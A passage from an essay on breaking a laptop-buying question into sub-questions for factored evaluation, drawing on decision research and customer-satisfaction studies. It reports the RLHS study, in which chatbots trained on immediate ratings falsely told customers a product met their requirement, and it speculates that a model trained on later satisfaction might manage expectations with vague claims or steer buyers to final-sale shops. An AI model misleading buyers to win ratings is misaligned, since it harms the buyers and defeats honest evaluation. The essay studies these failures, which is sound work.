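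Profiles also take up reading time and expose personal details. Attaching a 300-word profile to each assignment in Ought's 195-assignment tree would have added 58,500 words of reading and shown the asker's budget and habits to 22 people.

A second way is to give workers a pointer to the profile, which they can open when they need it. Ought proposed pointers in 2018 so that workers could ask about a whole book without copying it into the question. Workers who never open the profile don't have to read it and learn nothing private. Dividing the profile into parts, such as budget, software and travel, would further limit what they see. But workers have to realise that the profile matters to their task, and someone measuring battery life has no obvious reason to look up which programs the student uses.

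The third way is to send clarifying questions back to the asker, which Ought mentioned as a possible addition to its system. Workers read the least this way, and each learns only the answer to their own question. But the asker may have to answer dozens of overlapping questions and wait for the results. If the asker's preferences are unsettled, differently worded questions may also get conflicting answers. And workers can only ask about things that occur to them, which is also the main weakness of pointers.

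A sensible compromise would be to send the few strict requirements to every worker who chooses or rejects options, keep the rest behind a pointer, and ask clarifying questions only about gaps in the profile.

### A requirement that no worker sees

Suppose the student's course uses a statistics program that runs only on Windows. Laptops B and C can run it, but A cannot. One worker scores the batteries, another scores portability and a third scores speed, and none of them has a reason to think about software. Their scores are correct, and with the student's weights A still beats B by 0.80 to 0.47. The tree's answer is therefore A, although the right answer is B.

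Checking each step separately would not catch this mistake, because every step is right. The recommendation could therefore pass factored evaluation if no judge was assigned to look for missing requirements.

Adding Windows as a fourth attribute may not help either. Suppose it has a weight of 0.2, and B and C score 1 on it while A scores 0. The other weights shrink by a fifth to make room, so A's value becomes 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64 and B's becomes 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 = 0.576. A still wins, and would until the new weight reached about 0.25.

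In a weighted sum, high scores on other features can make up for an unmet requirement, so workers have to remove the options that fail a requirement before anyone adds up the scores. This is easy to arrange, because only the worker who lists the laptops and the one who checks the winner need to know the requirement. Discovering the requirement is harder, because a student who doesn't know that a program needs Windows won't mention Windows. The first step should therefore be to ask which programs the laptop must run, and another worker can then look up what each program needs.

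### Attributes that depend on each other

A second failure can occur even when every worker knows the asker's weights. Suppose a writer who likes to work in cafés weights battery at 0.4, portability at 0.2 and speed at 0.4. Another laptop, D, scores 1.0 on battery, 0.3 on portability and 0.9 on speed. Its weighted sum is 0.40 + 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.82, higher than A's 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.70.

But the writer will not carry a machine with a portability score below 0.5. Laptop D would stay on a desk beside a socket, where its battery is worth nothing to the writer, so its real value is 0.42. D ranked first of the four laptops under the weighted sum and now ranks third, behind A, still at 0.70, and B, at 0.44.

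Changing the weights cannot fix this in general. Raising the battery score from 0.4 to 1.0 should add 0.24 to a light laptop's score and nothing to a heavy one's, but any fixed weight adds the same amount to both. Cho explains that a weighted sum requires preferential independence, which roughly means that one attribute's contribution does not depend on the others.

In practice the error is often small. Cho cites several studies in which weighted sums came very close to people's real preferences although this condition did not quite hold. Dawes reports a more extreme case, an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people estimated the value of ellipses. The true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term depends on two attributes, yet an equally weighted sum of the three had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. Even with a correlation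 that high, the sum can rank the wrong option first, and the ellipses' values had no sudden cut-off like the writer's limit on weight.

Sub-questions about uses instead of attributes can avoid the problem. For example, "How many hours could this writer work in a café with each laptop?" makes one worker consider battery and portability together. That worker needs more context, including the writer's habits, and whoever designs the tree has to notice that the two attributes are connected before splitting the question.

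How finely the tree divides the attributes can also change the answer. Cho reviews two studies of how people's weights changed when more detailed attributes replaced a single one. In one, people evaluating cars weighted either cost per mile or its two parts, depreciation and yearly operating costs. Those who weighted the parts gave them more total weight than the others gave cost per mile.

If the same happened with laptops, splitting battery and portability into finer attributes would lower the weight on speed. That could switch the answer from B to A for an asker near the tie, even though the asker's needs hadn't changed.

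### Judgments from parts and judgments of the whole

Researchers began testing whether decomposition improves judgment decades before anyone proposed it for AI. Dawes compared experts' overall predictions with simple formulas that used the same information. The table shows how well each correlated with the true outcome. For the formulas with random weights, Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of weights per task and fixed only whether each weight was positive or negative, so that a better test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour.

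| What people predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

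Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at and describing it, but bad at combining their observations. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula based on the recorded features did. For the laptop tree, this suggests that workers should supply the scores and a calculator should do the comparison.

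Equal weights help an asker avoid C, but they are a poor way to choose between A and B, so the asker's own weights still matter. Equal weights give A 0.73, B 0.55 and C 0.47, a ranking that suits the student but would lead the video editor to reject B. Dawes notes that different weights give similar results as long as the attributes are not negatively correlated. Among laptops worth considering, the attributes often are negatively correlated, because once the dominated options are gone, any laptop that is better than another on one attribute must be worse on some other. In the Denver case, only eight bullets were left after the dominated ones were removed, and any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

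Dawes's tasks also had outcomes to predict, whereas a laptop's value depends on the asker. Studies of preferences usually measure random error by checking whether people give the same judgments twice. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) worked out how such errors combine when people estimate a probability from parts. According to Cho's summary, they concluded that decomposition can reduce error considerably, particularly when people can judge the parts more precisely than the whole. Adding more parts helps only up to a point. In *Random error in additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991) extended the analysis to weighted sums of preferences.

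The laptop formula shows why this works. If each attribute score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, and the weights are exact, the error in the weighted sum has standard deviation

σ√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

If an asker puts a weight of 0.4 on speed and 0.3 on each of the others, the weighted sum has an error of 0.58σ. Suppose σ is 0.1, a direct overall score for each laptop would also have an error of 0.1, and A's true lead over B is 0.11. If the errors follow a normal distribution, direct scoring ranks B above A about 22% of the time, compared with about 9% for the weighted sum.

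The advantage disappears if the attributes are so hard to judge that the error in each score exceeds about 0.17, because the weighted sum is then noisier than the direct score. It also shrinks if the errors are correlated, for example because one worker likes A and scores it generously on every attribute. Using separate workers for each attribute may help, though they could use the scale differently.

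Experiments partly support the theory. Ravinder (1992), in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, had people evaluate options both as a whole and one attribute at a time, then repeat the task. The attribute-by-attribute judgments had significantly less random error, and the number of attributes, three or five, made no significant difference. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* found that decomposition made business students' probability estimates for 32 general-knowledge questions more accurate as well as more reliable.

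In Cho's own experiment, people rated six hypothetical jobs in two sessions two weeks apart, using anything from a single overall rating to 12 detailed attributes. With more attributes, their scores changed less between sessions. But the correlation between the two sets of scores did not improve significantly, and Cho concluded that decomposition may not make the ranking of options more consistent. A buyer needs the ranking, because raising every laptop's score by the same amount doesn't change which one comes first.

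Morera and Budescu (1998), in *A Psychometric Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Principle in Multicriteria Decision-Making*, also got mixed results. They tested SMARTS, which combines weighted ratings of separate attributes, and the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which builds scores from comparisons of two items at a time. For the Analytic Hierarchy Process, the stability of rankings over time went against the divide-and-conquer principle. For SMARTS, a different measure of stability showed a trend against what the principle predicts for more complex decisions. Their later study, *Random error reduction in analytic hierarchies* (2001), found that judgments built from parts with the Analytic Hierarchy Process were more consistent than overall judgments. *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997), a dissertation on the same two techniques,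 concluded that the benefit of decomposition depends on the measure of success.

The evidence that decomposition makes scores more consistent is therefore better than the evidence that it does the same for choices. Consistency is also only part of what an asker needs, since the workers who overlooked Windows would recommend A every time.

### How well language models find out what people want

If AI models do the work, they have to ask about the asker's needs, understand the replies and still apply them many steps later. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, separated the first two abilities in a question-answering test. Extra training quickly taught models when to ask for clarification, but their final answers remained much less accurate, even when they had correctly decided whether to ask. Su and Healey think the models mainly struggle to interpret the user's reply. This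 suggests that a question tree needs a check on the profile as well as on the questions used to write it.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, tested whole conversations, including 377 based on product searches. Each begins with an ambiguous request that fits several products. A simulated user has one of them in mind, and the model can ask questions in its own words before answering. Its reward is

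R = U − C − P

where U is 1 for identifying the right product and 0 otherwise, C is a charge for the length of the model's messages, and P covers penalties such as those for irrelevant or redundant questions. A model's regret is the difference between its reward and that of a reference strategy with access to the same kinds of question. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how efficiently they asked, how well they coped with difficult users and when they stopped.

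This design works better for the student than for an asker who has not decided what matters. The simulated user always has one intended product, and the model loses points when that user gives an uncertain reply. A real buyer's most accurate answer may be "I'm not sure", and a model trained on this reward could learn to avoid questions that lead to that answer.

Remembering a preference is a separate problem, and it is easy to test badly. If a traveller prefers traditional inns and later asks for a traditional place to stay, a model can answer correctly without remembering the preference. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) avoids this by using later questions that do not hint at the preference, so that a natural answer is likely to violate it. The same method would work for the laptop tree if the asker mentioned the Windows program at the start and a worker much later faced a choice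 in which A looked best on everything except that program.

Even when a model asks good questions, the conversation can make the asker less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing earbuds, a smart lock or a car, each with three strict requirements. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before receiving a recommendation, and the other half received one immediately. The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance so that two of every three broke one requirement. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but a participant who said they would install it themselves could be recommended a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

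Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation before evaluating it, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also accepted more of the correct ones, 76% compared with 61%, so the questions made them more accepting in general. They accepted 60% of the flawed recommendations when the flaw was in a part of the task they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Seeing their stated preference followed may have made it harder for them to notice a broken requirement in the same part of the task.

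Zheng and colleagues planted the errors, so these figures do not measure how often models make them, but they do show that the asker is an unreliable final check, even with the requirements displayed next to the recommendation. In the laptop tree, a worker who took no part in the conversation should compare the winner with the list of requirements, and the asker should judge only what nobody else can.

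## The asker's later satisfaction as ground truth

If every worker overlooks the student's Windows program, the student will discover the mistake after buying laptop A and trying to install the program. Experimenters could therefore let askers buy what an adviser recommends, wait until they have used it, and then ask how satisfied they are. The adviser with the most satisfied askers would get the highest score.

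### Ratings, regret, returns and repeat purchases

Researchers and shops measure satisfaction in several ways, which are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What the student does |
|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Rates the advice before finding out how the laptop works in practice |
| Later satisfaction | Rates the laptop after using it for some months |
| Regret | Reports wishing they had bought something else |
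| Return | Sends the laptop back |
| Repeat purchase | Buys the same brand again |

These measures can disagree. A student who is happy with A may start to regret it after borrowing a classmate's faster machine. Another may dislike A from the second week but keep it because moving the files again is too much trouble. A third may love it but buy a different brand four years later because she has become a video editor. Repeat purchases also take a long time to happen, and people sometimes buy the same brand again only because their accessories fit it. Researchers can't use returns or repeat purchases to judge satisfaction with laser eye surgery, because nobody can return it and few people have it twice.

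Of the five, later satisfaction asks most directly how well the purchase turned out for this person.

### The case for asking owners

An advantage of later satisfaction over a written profile is that the asker doesn't have to know their needs in advance. A student may not be able to say exactly how much speed they would give up for a lighter machine, but after three months they know whether the weight bothers them. Their rating also reflects things nobody thought to ask about, such as a keyboard they can't stand. The researcher doesn't have to list attributes or assign weights to them.

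The rating also reflects how well the purchase turned out. In the laptop tree, every worker could score the attributes correctly and the tree could still recommend a laptop that didn't run the student's software. A judge who checked each step would approve them all, but the student would rate the laptop poorly.

Finally, marketing should have less influence on someone who has used the product. A vivid story about carrying laptop B through airports may sway the student before the purchase, but a few months later the student will know whether they have carried it through any.

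### An experiment with hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this last idea on AI shopping assistants. They wanted to fix a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training AI models to give responses that people prefer. People usually judge a response straight away, so they have to predict how well the advice will work out, and the AI can influence that prediction. A shopping assistant trained this way may learn to make a television sound better than it is because this gets better ratings.

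Liang and colleagues distinguish the foresight value of advice from its hindsight value. The foresight value is the benefit a person expects, given what they believe at the end of the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit expected by a source that the conversation cannot affect. Exaggerating a television's features raises the foresight value by changing the person's beliefs, but it does not change what the television can do.

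Their main test was a simulated marketplace with ten kinds of product, including televisions and laptops. Each customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. A listing could describe a feature favourably or unfavourably, or leave it unspecified. The chatbot could see the full listings, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. The customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wanted the lowest price.

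Liang and colleagues scored each purchase with a formula they call true utility:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing
- U = −1 if the customer buys an option that does not meet the requirement
- U = (lowest price of any option that meets the requirement) ÷ (price paid) otherwise

In one example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Television A costs $1,860 and television C costs $1,438, and both have it. Television B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't specify a resolution. Buying C therefore scores 1, buying A scores 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77, and buying B scores −1. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it, while one trained with hindsight recommended C.

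The training data came from simulated customers who visited two shops and said which shop's service they preferred. For the immediate-feedback chatbots, customers compared the shops right after the conversations. For the hindsight chatbots, each customer first decided what to buy, and an AI model then simulated the outcome. In the main version, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, buyers learned whether their own purchase met the requirement before they compared the shops.

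The table gives results for the model Llama-2-7b under two training methods. DPO trains the model directly on recorded comparisons, while PPO has it produce new responses during training and rewards those a second model predicts people will like. The ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
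| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Customers gave the immediate-feedback chatbots nearly the highest possible satisfaction ratings, but most of their purchases were bad. As training went on, ratings rose and utility fell. Under the formula, both chatbots scored below 0, the score a chatbot would get if it talked every customer out of buying anything.

### The study with human shoppers

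Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people talked to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten talked to one trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8b trained with DPO. Each participant received a requirement, could ask about the relevant feature and the price, and read replies the chatbot had produced in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

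| Measure | Immediate-feedback chatbot (standard deviation) | Hindsight chatbot (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 (0.94) | 3.69 (1.05) |
| Hindsight rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 (1.55) | 3.71 (1.10) |
| True utility | −0.16 (0.87) | 0.43 (0.60) |
| Regret rate | 0.64 (0.48) | 0.23 (0.42) |

The immediate ratings were nearly identical, so they could not show which chatbot gave better advice. The hindsight ratings differed by more than a point. Among people who used the hindsight chatbot, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases. Liang and colleagues found no such significant correlation for the other chatbot.

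This is good evidence against using immediate ratings as ground truth. It is much weaker evidence for using the later satisfaction of real owners, because nobody in the study owned anything, and the typical participant finished in under five minutes. The study assigned participants their requirements, and buyers learned afterwards only whether the product met them. Someone who must have 8K resolution and then learns that the television lacks it has little choice but to give a lower rating. A real owner might find that they can't see the difference from their sofa, or that the television has 8K resolution but its remote control is infuriating. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more about the outcome before their second rating.

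The simulated customers raise a similar problem. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the AI customer agreed with the majority every time. That is reassuring when everyone in a scenario has the same requirement, but when the answer depends on personal preference, the majority's favourite may be wrong for the person asking. A simulation of how the student will feel about a laptop next spring would have to predict the student's tastes, which is what the experimenter was trying to find out. Liang and colleagues suggest adding models of individual users in future work.

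*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up, used the marketplace task and other benchmarks to test the chatbots that Liang and colleagues had trained with RLHF. It reports that RLHF systematically made models more indifferent to whether their statements were true. This result strengthens the case against immediate ratings, but the paper does not test later ones. As of late 2026, no follow-up appears to have repeated the hindsight comparison with people who bought and used real products.

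### How long to wait

Liang and colleagues also calculated how far a rating can mislead if it comes too early. Suppose a purchase brings some benefit each month, and each month counts for γ times as much as the one before. If raters have seen the outcome up to month N, their estimate of the difference between two advisers can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) ÷ (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible monthly benefits. With benefits between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, for example, the largest possible difference between two advisers is 10. The error can be as large as 9 at N = 0, 2.5 after a year and 0.2 after three years.

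These are worst cases, and many faults show up in the first week. But a worn-out battery doesn't, and if judging an AI adviser takes three years, its developer will have replaced it by then. People also drop out of studies. In a survey of job seekers described below, only 56% of the original participants answered the last questionnaire, about six months after the first.

### The product the asker never tried

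Even after three years, an asker who bought B instead of A can report only whether B has been fine. They haven't owned A, so they can't tell from experience whether it would have been better.

A simulated customer asked a chatbot trained with partial hindsight for the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A cost $950 and dishwasher B cost $770, and both had adjustable racks, but the chatbot said that only A did, so the customer bought A. Because A met the requirement, partial hindsight gave the customer no reason to complain, although the utility was only 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81. Liang and colleagues present this as a shortcoming of partial hindsight and note that it may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. They also trained chatbots with "oracle hindsight", in which the customer received all the outcome information.

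In a simulation, the researcher can show customers the listings of all three dishwashers. A real buyer can read the specifications of the laptop they rejected, but cannot know what owning it would have been like.

The gap matters most when both options are decent. Satisfaction ratings would probably expose an adviser who recommended a laptop that couldn't run the student's required software, but are much less likely to expose one who recommended the second-best laptop every time.

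### Ratings depend on expectations

Someone who expected little may be delighted with a product that disappoints someone who expected more. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), Oliver models customer satisfaction as depending on what people expected and how far the result exceeded or fell short of it. Researchers call this gap disconfirmation. The evidence came from a two-stage field study of people who had a flu vaccination and people who did not.

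Later research found that expectations play a large role in satisfaction. Szymanski and Henard (2001), in *Customer Satisfaction*, combined the results of many studies and found that disconfirmation and equity (roughly, whether customers feel fairly treated) had the strongest average relationships with satisfaction. Mishra and Min (2013), in *Uncovering the effect of selected moderators on the disconfirmation-satisfaction relationship*, found that disconfirmation affects satisfaction more for physical goods than for services, so laptop ratings may be especially vulnerable to the buyer's expectations. They also found that more than half of the variation between results remained unexplained, which makes it hard to correct a rating for expectations.

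A simple linear version of the model shows what an adviser could do with this. Let P be how well the laptop performs for the asker, E what the asker expected, and S the satisfaction rating, all on the same five-point scale:

S = E + k(P − E)

If k = 1, then S = P, and the rating depends only on performance. For any other k, the adviser can change the rating by changing what the asker expects. Suppose A would perform at 4.5 for the student and B at 4.0. An adviser who recommends A and describes it accurately gets a rating of 4.5.

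With k = 1.5, surprises count for more than they should. An adviser who sells the student B but keeps expectations down to 3.0 gets a rating of 3.0 + 1.5 × 1.0 = 4.5. With k = 0.5, people partly see what they expected to see, so the adviser gains by exaggerating. Promising a 5.0 gives a rating of 5.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 4.5. In both cases the worse laptop gets the same rating as the better one.

Rating an answer in hindsight reduces the incentive to make false claims that the customer can later check, but it may leave an incentive to mislead with vaguer ones. In the marketplace study, a customer who had been promised 8K resolution could check whether the product had it. "This is a solid machine, though don't expect miracles" is harder to check, and an AI model trained on later satisfaction could learn when to use such a line.

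Most of the evidence linking expectations to satisfaction is correlational. Experiments in which researchers set people's expectations are more informative, and some of these concern public services. *The Expectancy-Disconfirmation Model and Citizen Satisfaction with Public Services*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, reports that this model has become the main explanation of satisfaction with such services. FORRT's *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy-Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat a 2013 experiment. One succeeded, and the other reproduced the original findings in two of its three studies. The third study indicated that people used information about expectations to anchor their view of performance they had already experienced. If that also applies to shopping, even a message sent after delivery might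 change a buyer's rating.

### People come to favour what they chose

Owners may also talk themselves into liking a product. Brehm, in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), tested this with 225 students, who rated eight household goods worth about $15 to $30 each, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio. As payment, most of them could choose one of two items that Brehm had selected from the eight. He boxed up the chosen item, tied the box with string and put it with the student's belongings. The student then rated everything again. (Afterwards he explained the experiment and kept the toaster.)

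Brehm expected a close choice to cause discomfort, known as cognitive dissonance, because the rejected item had attractions too. Students could reduce the discomfort by thinking better of the item they had chosen and worse of the one they had rejected. They rated the goods twice on an eight-point scale, and between the two ratings they read reports on four of the goods. The table shows how the ratings changed, after correcting for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the average. It covers the students whose reports did not include the items they had chosen between, and a group who received an item as a gift.

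| Situation | Item received | Item rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Close choice | +0.26 | −0.66 |
| Easier choice | +0.38 | −0.24 |
| Gift, no choice | 0.00 | none |

The gift group's results suggest that choosing an item, and not merely owning it, caused the change. But some fifty years later, other researchers pointed out a flaw in the design. If a student rates the toaster and the lamp almost equally and then picks the toaster, the choice is evidence that the student liked the toaster more all along and that the first ratings were slightly off. The second ratings may differ only because they are more accurate. Brehm's analysis also left out 48 students who chose the item they had rated lower, although he reported that leaving them out did not explain the result.

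Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that had removed this flaw, with 2,191 participants. They still found an effect of choice on preferences of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and no sign that unpublished failures explained it. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* addressed the flaw by having people choose between holiday destinations blind, so that existing preferences could not guide them, and their ratings of the destinations still changed.

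The effect does have limits. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) object that such experiments used hypothetical options, relied on ratings instead of real choices and often deceived participants. In their own preregistered experiment, people chose between money lotteries that they could win. The first choice was between a target lottery and one that was obviously better or worse, so the experimenters could determine at random whether people took or rejected the target. When participants later chose between the target and a new lottery, they picked the target almost equally often whether they had taken or rejected it before. However, an obvious choice between lotteries should cause little dissonance, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic did not study choices that involve trade-offs, as choosing a laptop usually does.

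If buying a laptop raised everyone's opinion of it by the same 0.3 points, two advisers' average ratings would rise equally and an experimenter could still compare them, at least until ratings reached the top of the scale. Reports of regret are more likely to be distorted. In Brehm's close choices, ratings of the rejected item fell more than ratings of the chosen one rose. Owners who think less of the laptop they turned down will report little regret, however poor the advice was.

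### Choices that people can reverse

*Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) found that people grow fonder of a choice when they cannot change it. Harvard students learned to take and print photographs, then each had to give up one of two favourite prints. Some had a few days to swap the prints, while others had to make a final decision on the spot. Those who could not swap came to prefer the print they kept more strongly than those who could swap did. The difference remained about a week later, when the chance to swap had gone.

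In that experiment, students who knew their decision was final might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran another in which students ranked nine art posters, chose between the ones they had ranked third and fourth, and only then learned whether they could exchange their choice. Fifteen minutes later they ranked the posters again. The chosen poster rose by an average of 0.71 places among students who could not exchange it and did not rise among those who could. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, expected that being able to exchange a poster would make no difference. Both experiments were small, with 25 students in the main comparison of the first and 29 in that of the second, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

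If the effect holds for products, a generous returns policy could lower the ratings of good advice. Two advisers' scores would be comparable only if they sent people to shops with the same returns terms. An AI model trained on later satisfaction might learn to recommend shops where all sales are final. Askers would probably object, since most of Gilbert and Ebert's participants wanted to be able to change their minds. It would be odd to count them as better served because they had lost that option.

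### Careful choosers who feel worse

Ratings also vary with the kind of person who gives them. Psychologists distinguish maximizers, who search for the best option, from satisficers, who stop at the first one that is good enough. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz followed final-year students from 11 American colleges and universities as they looked for jobs. They gave 548 students a questionnaire measuring their tendency to maximize in November 2001, and surveyed the students again in February and May.

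Students in the more maximizing half found jobs with an average salary of $44,515, compared with $37,085 for the others. But they were less satisfied with those jobs, averaging 7.02 on a nine-point scale compared with 7.58. This difference remained after Iyengar and colleagues controlled for salary, university rank, grades and several other characteristics. An experimenter who used satisfaction as the answer key would conclude that the maximizers had chosen worse, while one who used salary would conclude the opposite.

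Neither conclusion is safe. A better-paid job may have longer hours or a worse boss, and the students had not started work yet, so they were rating an offer rather than a job. Maximizers also felt more stressed and pessimistic in November, before most of them had anything to choose between, which suggests that they may generally give gloomier ratings. One item on the questionnaire is about whether people struggle to find clothes they really love, so it partly measures dissatisfaction. *Are maximizers really unhappy?* reconsiders how researchers measure maximizing.

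A difference in temperament is harmless in an experiment if each adviser gets a similar mix of people. Advice that changes how people think about their options is more worrying. In the job study, maximizers' lower satisfaction was linked to fantasies about jobs they weren't pursuing and to wishing they had considered more jobs. A question tree that shows the student 40 laptops and every trade-off between them might find the best one but leave the student thinking about the other 39. Whether that counts against the advice depends on whether the student wanted the best laptop or peace of mind.

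### How many buyers an experiment needs

Even without these distortions, later satisfaction gives a weak signal. Suppose the better-suited of two laptops gets an average rating of 4.5 and the other gets 4.0. An adviser who always recommends the right laptop will average 4.5, while one who flips a coin will average 4.25. Perfect advice therefore scores only 0.25 points higher than guessing.

The number of buyers needed in each group is approximately

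n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² ÷ d²

where d is the gap and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. If σ = 1, then n = 15.7 ÷ 0.0625, or about 250 buyers per group. Realistic comparisons need far more.

| Recommendations that are right | Expected gap in ratings | Buyers per group |
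|---|---|---|
| 100% against 50% | 0.25 | about 250 |
| 75% against 50% | 0.125 | about 1,000 |
| 90% against 80% | 0.05 | about 6,300 |

These figures assume that everyone follows the advice and answers the survey. If only 60% follow it and the rest buy the laptop they would have bought without it, the gap between perfect advice and a coin flip shrinks to 0.15 points, and the experiment needs about 700 buyers per group. If 56% of buyers answer the survey, as in the job study, researchers have to recruit about 1,250 per group.

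By contrast, an experimenter who already knew the right laptop for each person could tell perfect advice from a coin flip with about a dozen askers per group. Liang and colleagues detected a difference with 100 people per chatbot because the gap in hindsight ratings was 1.06 points. At the spread they observed, about 25 people per group would have been enough. Their chatbots differed in how often customers bought something that failed an absolute requirement, a much larger difference than that between two decent laptops.

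### Assigning the advice at random

Researchers can remove some of these problems by assigning askers to advisers at random. This spreads maximizers, people with high hopes and people who never give a five roughly evenly between the groups. Otherwise, the better adviser might look worse because fussier people chose it.

Randomization doesn't correct for ways that advisers influence the ratings themselves, such as lowering buyers' expectations. An experiment could avoid this by letting advisers choose the laptop but not describe it. Every buyer of laptop A would receive the same neutral description, whichever adviser had recommended it, and every laptop would come with the same returns policy. This would test how well advisers choose products, but it would leave out their explanations, which are part of good advice.

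The result would also be only a score for each adviser. A difference of 0.25 points between two groups would show that one adviser did better on average, but not which laptop was right for any particular student. Researchers therefore couldn't use it alone to check whether a judge in factored evaluation picked the right answer to one question.

### Letting the asker try both

The most direct way to supply the missing comparison is to lend the asker both laptops, perhaps for two weeks each and in random order. The adviser recommends one beforehand, and the researcher hides the recommendation from the asker until the asker has rated both. The adviser's score is the rating of the recommended laptop minus the rating of the other.

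This needs far fewer people. In the example, a perfect adviser would score 0.5 on average and a coin flip would score 0. Comparing two ratings from the same person also cancels out that person's tendency to rate everything high or low. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of 1, and about 32 askers are enough to distinguish perfect advice from chance.

Trials also produce a verdict for each asker, but not a very reliable one. If all the spread in those differences is normally distributed noise, the asker will rate the better-suited laptop higher only about 69% of the time. Repeating the trial would make the verdict more reliable, but the asker might lose patience.

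Trials suit headphones and laptops better than cars, and they are impossible for laser eye surgery. They also favour qualities that show up within a fortnight. A student who tries both laptops during the holidays won't learn much about carrying them between lectures. Borrowers also know they will give each laptop back, so on Gilbert and Ebert's evidence they may like both less than an owner would. This does little harm to the comparison, because it applies to both laptops equally.

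### Offering a switch later

A cheaper test is to let the asker buy one laptop and then, after say two months, offer a free exchange for the other. Unlike a refund, this offer names the alternative, which prompts the asker to compare the two. The asker's decision has real consequences, so it may be more informative than a rating out of five.

The offer should come as a surprise, because an owner who knows about it from the start may never settle into the purchase, as happened with the students who could swap their prints. It should also compensate owners for the trouble of moving files and programs, or people will refuse for reasons unrelated to which laptop is better.

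An owner's refusal to swap laptops is weak evidence that the original choice was right. In Gilbert and Ebert's photography course, only one of the students who could swap prints asked to do so. Owners may have come to think less of the laptop they rejected, and they still haven't used it. Acceptances are more informative, since the owner has to overcome habit and loyalty to an earlier choice, but if both laptops are decent, there may be too few acceptances to compare advisers.

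Combining the two methods would fix part of this. Two months after the purchase, the researcher could lend the owner the rejected laptop for two weeks and then let them keep whichever they prefer. The owner would then have used both laptops, but A for four times as long. A student already used to A's keyboard would choose B only if it were noticeably better.

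## The asker's considered preference as ground truth

Later satisfaction takes months to measure, and most owners never try the laptop they turned down. An experimenter could instead ask the student to choose between A and B before buying either, once the student has the relevant facts and has had a few days to think. That choice is the student's considered preference. It is quick to collect, compares the two laptops directly and is specific to each asker, so researchers could use it to check whether a judge picked the right answer to a particular question.

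### First reactions, purchases and considered preferences

Suppose the student sees both laptops in a shop and has a first reaction in favor of B because it feels fast. Over the next week, the student reads the specifications, finds out that B's battery would run out before the last lecture, carries a bag as heavy as B across campus, and forms a considered preference for A. The student then buys B anyway, because A is out of stock and the old laptop has just broken. A researcher who used shop records as the answer key would mark A as wrong, although the student still thinks A is the better choice.

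A considered preference can also be mistaken. After a week of reading, a student might still not know that next year's statistics program needs Windows. The ground truth could instead be what the student would want if they knew everything relevant, but experimenters have no fully informed student to interview.

### What a fully informed self would want

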